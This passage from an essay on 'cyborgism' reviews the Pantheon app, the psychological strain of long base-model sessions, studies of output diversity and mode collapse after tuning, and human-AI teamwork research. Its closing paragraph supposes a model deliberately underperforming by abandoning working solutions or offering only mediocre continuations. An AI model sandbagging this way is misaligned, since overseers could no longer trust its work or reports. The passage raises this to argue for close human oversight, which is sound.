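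In July 2024, Kees and the software engineer Sofia Vanhanen released a more developed tool, an app called Pantheon. In *Pantheon Interface*, they describe it as the reverse of most AI apps, because the AI prompts the person. The user types out a train of thought in short entries, and AI characters called daemons add questions and comments. Each daemon reads the user's entries but not any daemon's comments, including its own. Kees and Vanhanen saw this as a limitation and hoped to remove it, but keeping the daemons' words out of the context also prevents the kind of drift that spoils long sessions with a base model.

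Kees and Vanhanen had planned to give base models a much larger role. After a lot of work on prompts, they found some that produced characters with interesting personalities. But the characters' output always became chaotic nonsense once the model was given the user's own notes, which looked nothing like the prompt. In the released version, chat models play the daemons and a base model only predicts what the user will write next. Of all the practitioners' reports, this one is the strongest evidence against base models, because Kees had helped start the agenda and wanted base models to work.

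Sameness became a problem again with the chat models. To avoid canned replies, each of Pantheon's default daemons drafts a long list of responses and then narrows it down, favouring surprising ones. One user read the rejected drafts and preferred many of them, because an obvious follow-up question would have been more useful. The developers had often felt the same. A loom would have shown the user all the drafts.

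Kees and Vanhanen found the app especially useful for getting past an empty page and keeping a train of thought going. They also said that at worst it would be a rubber duck, the toy to which programmers explain their code to find mistakes. Typing out one's thoughts may help even if nothing replies. Users can turn the daemons off, so it would be fairly easy to compare writing with and without them.

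### What long sessions do to people

Flipnash, the commenter who had warned about losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, eventually gave up the practice. They said that immersion leaves a person open to being hurt by what the characters say, and that it is easy to lose sleep, especially with "the weight of the world" on one's shoulders. They advised getting enough sleep and steering the model away from hopeless lines of thought. Another commenter had the opposite experience on AI Dungeon, feeling most completely themselves when their thoughts were intertwined with the AI's.

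janus took the warning seriously. In replies to several commenters, janus agreed that cyborgism is psychologically fraught and thought that only healthy and resilient people should take it up. janus considered emotional attachment less likely with a base model than with a chatbot, which presents one stable character, and reported no ill effects from a great deal of use. When someone else warned that simulators can be addictive for a person trying to escape the real world, janus replied that the project would have to rely on people who cared more about solving alignment than about escapism. janus expected most people who took up cyborgism to work on alignment to stay on task, partly because the experience is disturbing as well as fun.

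Seeing several branches at once plausibly gave janus some emotional distance, since a cruel remark probably hurts less beside five different ones. But this protection depends on how many completions are on the screen. Someone who prunes as the camp team did has the least protection deep in a branch, after reading a long stretch of continuous text.

These accounts show that some people have had bad experiences, but not how many. People who stopped because of the distress may never have joined the discussion, and when someone is becoming disoriented, other people may notice first. Sleep records, or the observations of a friend who saw the person before and after, would be better evidence than the user's own impression of being fine.

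## Controlled tests of output variety and of people working with AI

The case for looming assumes that tuning narrows the range of a model's output and that a person working with a model does better than either would alone. Experiments can check both assumptions, but researchers have tested the first much more directly than the second.

### Mode collapse and a mistaken example

*The Compleat Cybornaut* distinguishes two parts of mode collapse, the sameness that users of tuned models had tried to reduce by raising the temperature. One is a general loss of variety, and the other is the growth of attractors, which are outcomes the model reaches even when the user changes the prompt. Base models have attractors too, but a small change in the text is more likely to lead them to a different outcome.

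The guide describes this narrowing as a continuation of ordinary training. Initial training narrows a network's possible outputs to the kind of text people write, and tuning narrows them further. But tuning works only through the model's outputs, and many different internal changes could produce outputs that raters like, so the trainers can't easily tell what else they have changed.

As an example, the guide points to janus's comparison of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, which it calls the equivalent base model. janus originally blamed RLHF for the difference, but reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, before the guide came out, that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI explained that it had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, in this case ones that people had written or rated 7 out of 7. RLHF may still have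 had an indirect effect, since earlier models wrote many of those examples and OpenAI didn't say how it had trained those models. The comparison also used the wrong base model, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002.

A 2023 post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, repeated some of janus's tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Text-davinci-002 had strongly favoured 97 when janus asked for a random number up to 100, but text-davinci-003 did not. Over several prompts, the base model's numbers were not consistently more random than the tuned models'.

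The writer gwern objected that counting the options for the next token misses what users notice. If every story ends in a wedding, the model has collapsed, even if it can reach that ending in many ways. gwern suggested comparing whole answers by meaning. Most later studies do this by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and checking how close the lists are.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

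In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. The tuned models favoured 7, and Meta's own tuned version chose it most of the time.

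The models also played a hiding game against an opponent that knew their probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. A perfectly random player's win rate would be 71 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The larger base model's margin was 51 points, and the best of its tuned versions had a margin of 6.

The poetry test matters more here, because ordinary software can already produce random numbers. West and Potts had the larger base model and two of its tuned versions each write five four-line poems on each of four topics, then collected 720 paired judgements from people. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, which would happen about 1% of the time if each model were equally likely to win. One of its poems about coffee ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the readers' favourite on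 only one topic. Most of its poems ranked low, but only the top poem on each topic counted as a win, and someone using a loom is also looking for the best output.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines the stage of tuning at which variety disappears. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, using 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

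| Version | Imitating examples | Better and worse pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Tuning clearly reduced the variety of the output, but most of the reduction came from training the models to imitate examples, the same kind of training that produced text-davinci-002. Think learned from the answers of only two other models. Instruct used more sources and lost less variety at that stage, but it ended up with about as little. This suggests that the guide was wrong to single out RLHF. It doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because Olmo's reinforcement learning mostly rewarded answers that a program could check and didn't rely on human ratings.

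### Variety among good answers

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers. Less than 10% remained on one programming test, 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers had another language model judge them. Sixteen stories from the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, and tuning reduced this to about 2.6. But the judge chose a tuned model's story over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

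If a single base story has at most a 3% chance of beating a tuned one, a cyborgist who keeps only the best of ten has at most a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A cyborgist could still object that the judge was also a tuned model and may have favored the kind of writing tuned models produce. Human readers may not judge originality much better, since in West and Potts's poetry test they preferred pleasant poems, and their preferences were almost unrelated to originality.

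Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combined variety and quality in one measure:

effective diversity = number of different valid outputs / number of outputs generated

Suppose a base model writes 20 programs, of which four run and all four do different things, so it scores 0.2. If a tuned model also writes 20, of which 16 run but do only eight different things, it scores 0.4. The tuned model scores higher because it produces more distinct working programs, even though its working programs are more alike.

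Shypula and colleagues found this pattern on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Models tuned on preferences had less variety among their working programs than base models, but so many more of their programs worked that they produced more distinct working programs overall. The tuned models also did better on 100 story prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

This measure is more useful than variety alone for a researcher who has to read every completion. But its standard for programs is low, since they only need to run without an error and return something. It also scores complete outputs, whereas someone using a loom can discard a bad sentence before the model builds on it. Being able to do this probably helps more with a base model than a tuned one, because the base model makes more mistakes.

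### Getting variety from a tuned model

If a better prompt could restore variety to a tuned model's output, there would be less reason to put up with a base model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a tuned model for several answers at once, with a probability for each.

They think models collapse partly because people who rate answers prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that were equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. If training rewards typical text, then among equally good answers the tuned model's probabilities become

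p(tuned) ∝ p(base)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. With γ = 2, a joke that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. The raters' preference explains a loss of variety from training on preferences, but not the losses from training a model to imitate examples.

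On a poetry task, a tuned 70-billion-parameter model kept 24% of its base model's variety when Zhang and colleagues asked for one poem at a time. Their prompting method raised this to 67%. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 with the ordinary prompt and 3.01 with the new one.

The benefit may not come from asking for probabilities, however. A plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, almost as high, though a plain list did little for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for answers with probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers together without them. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and the request with probabilities covered 87%.

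More variety in the embeddings doesn't always mean more ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that this number is less alarming than it looks, because two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and 20–32% of such pairs score above 0.8. It is also unclear how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

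They then asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using five prompts that encouraged originality. All five prompts increased the variety in the embeddings. The best prompts also reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34%, not counting answers that were hard to classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to at most 4.0, an increase that could easily be chance. A clever prompt may therefore give a researcher fewer new ideas than the embeddings suggest.

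### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Results were better for creating content than for making decisions, and better when the person alone outperformed the AI alone.

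Both conditions favoured cyborgism in 2023, when looming was creative work and people were much better than models at alignment research. The second favours it less as models improve. But requiring the pair to do better than either the person or the model alone is a demanding test. A researcher may benefit from a model even if the pair does no better than the model alone, provided there is a good safety reason to keep the person involved.

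A September 2026 paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results were somewhat better in studies that told people whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people also got this feedback and worse teamwork when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so these patterns are only weak evidence about the cause.

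It partly supports the cyborgists' emphasis on practice. Someone using a loom quickly learns what kind of text a prompt produces, but may have to wait months to find out whether a research idea was any good. In the meantime, a fluent explanation could mislead them.

A writing experiment by Padmakumar and He compares base and tuned models more directly. Shypula and colleagues report that people who wrote essays with a model tuned by RLHF produced a less varied set than people who wrote with a base model. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a brainstorming study by Anderson and colleagues (2024), in which people using ChatGPT had less distinct ideas. The essay result supports the preference for base models, but more variety across many writers' essays doesn't mean that any one writer had better ideas.

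There seems to be no controlled trial of looming itself. These studies test parts of the method, such as the choice of model or the use of AI advice, but none compares researchers who steer through a tree of completions with researchers who don't.

### The person as the bottleneck

The main objection to close steering is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out the benefit of speeding up part of a computation, gives the limit:

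speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original working time that stays with the person, and k is how many times faster AI does the rest. If h is 0.4 and k is 10, the whole job goes about 2.2 times faster. However fast the AI is, the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 times.

In looming, the person accounts for much more than 40% of the time. Eight completions of 80 tokens come to about 480 words, which take two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the model takes five seconds to write them, reading takes up 96% of the time spent on that step, and an instant model would save only those five seconds.

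Supporters of the agenda can reasonably reply that Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job, while they hope looms will help people find ideas they would otherwise miss. Ten hours spent on a good research direction may be worth more than an afternoon in which an agent finishes a bad one. A better model could also produce fewer useless completions, which would reduce the reading.

Safety is another reason to accept the delay. *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests that a person's intuition may matter at critical steps that nobody can identify in advance, and says people shouldn't hand those steps over to models. If models become able to do alignment research alone, the guide predicts that cyborgism will matter mainly as a way of limiting what they do. This is a good argument for keeping a person involved, but it doesn't show that the person needs to choose every paragraph.

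### When a model could make the choices itself

Apart from speed, the value of close steering depends on whether the person chooses better than the model would. Choosing the next experiment is much like choosing a branch. If a model chose experiments better than its user did, the user would often make the research less efficient by overruling it. That would be a strong argument against close steering, though it wouldn't show that the model could also decide what is worth studying.

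Even a person with better judgement than the model doesn't need to steer every step. They could ask an agent for five complete drafts and choose the best, which would take much less effort than steering each one. But an early mistake in a draft would already have shaped the rest of it.

Watching the work closely would matter more if a model might deliberately underperform. Someone who followed the model step by step would be more likely to see it abandon a working solution than someone who read only the final report. But steering the model through a loom wouldn't solve the problem, because it could offer eight mediocre continuations to choose from.
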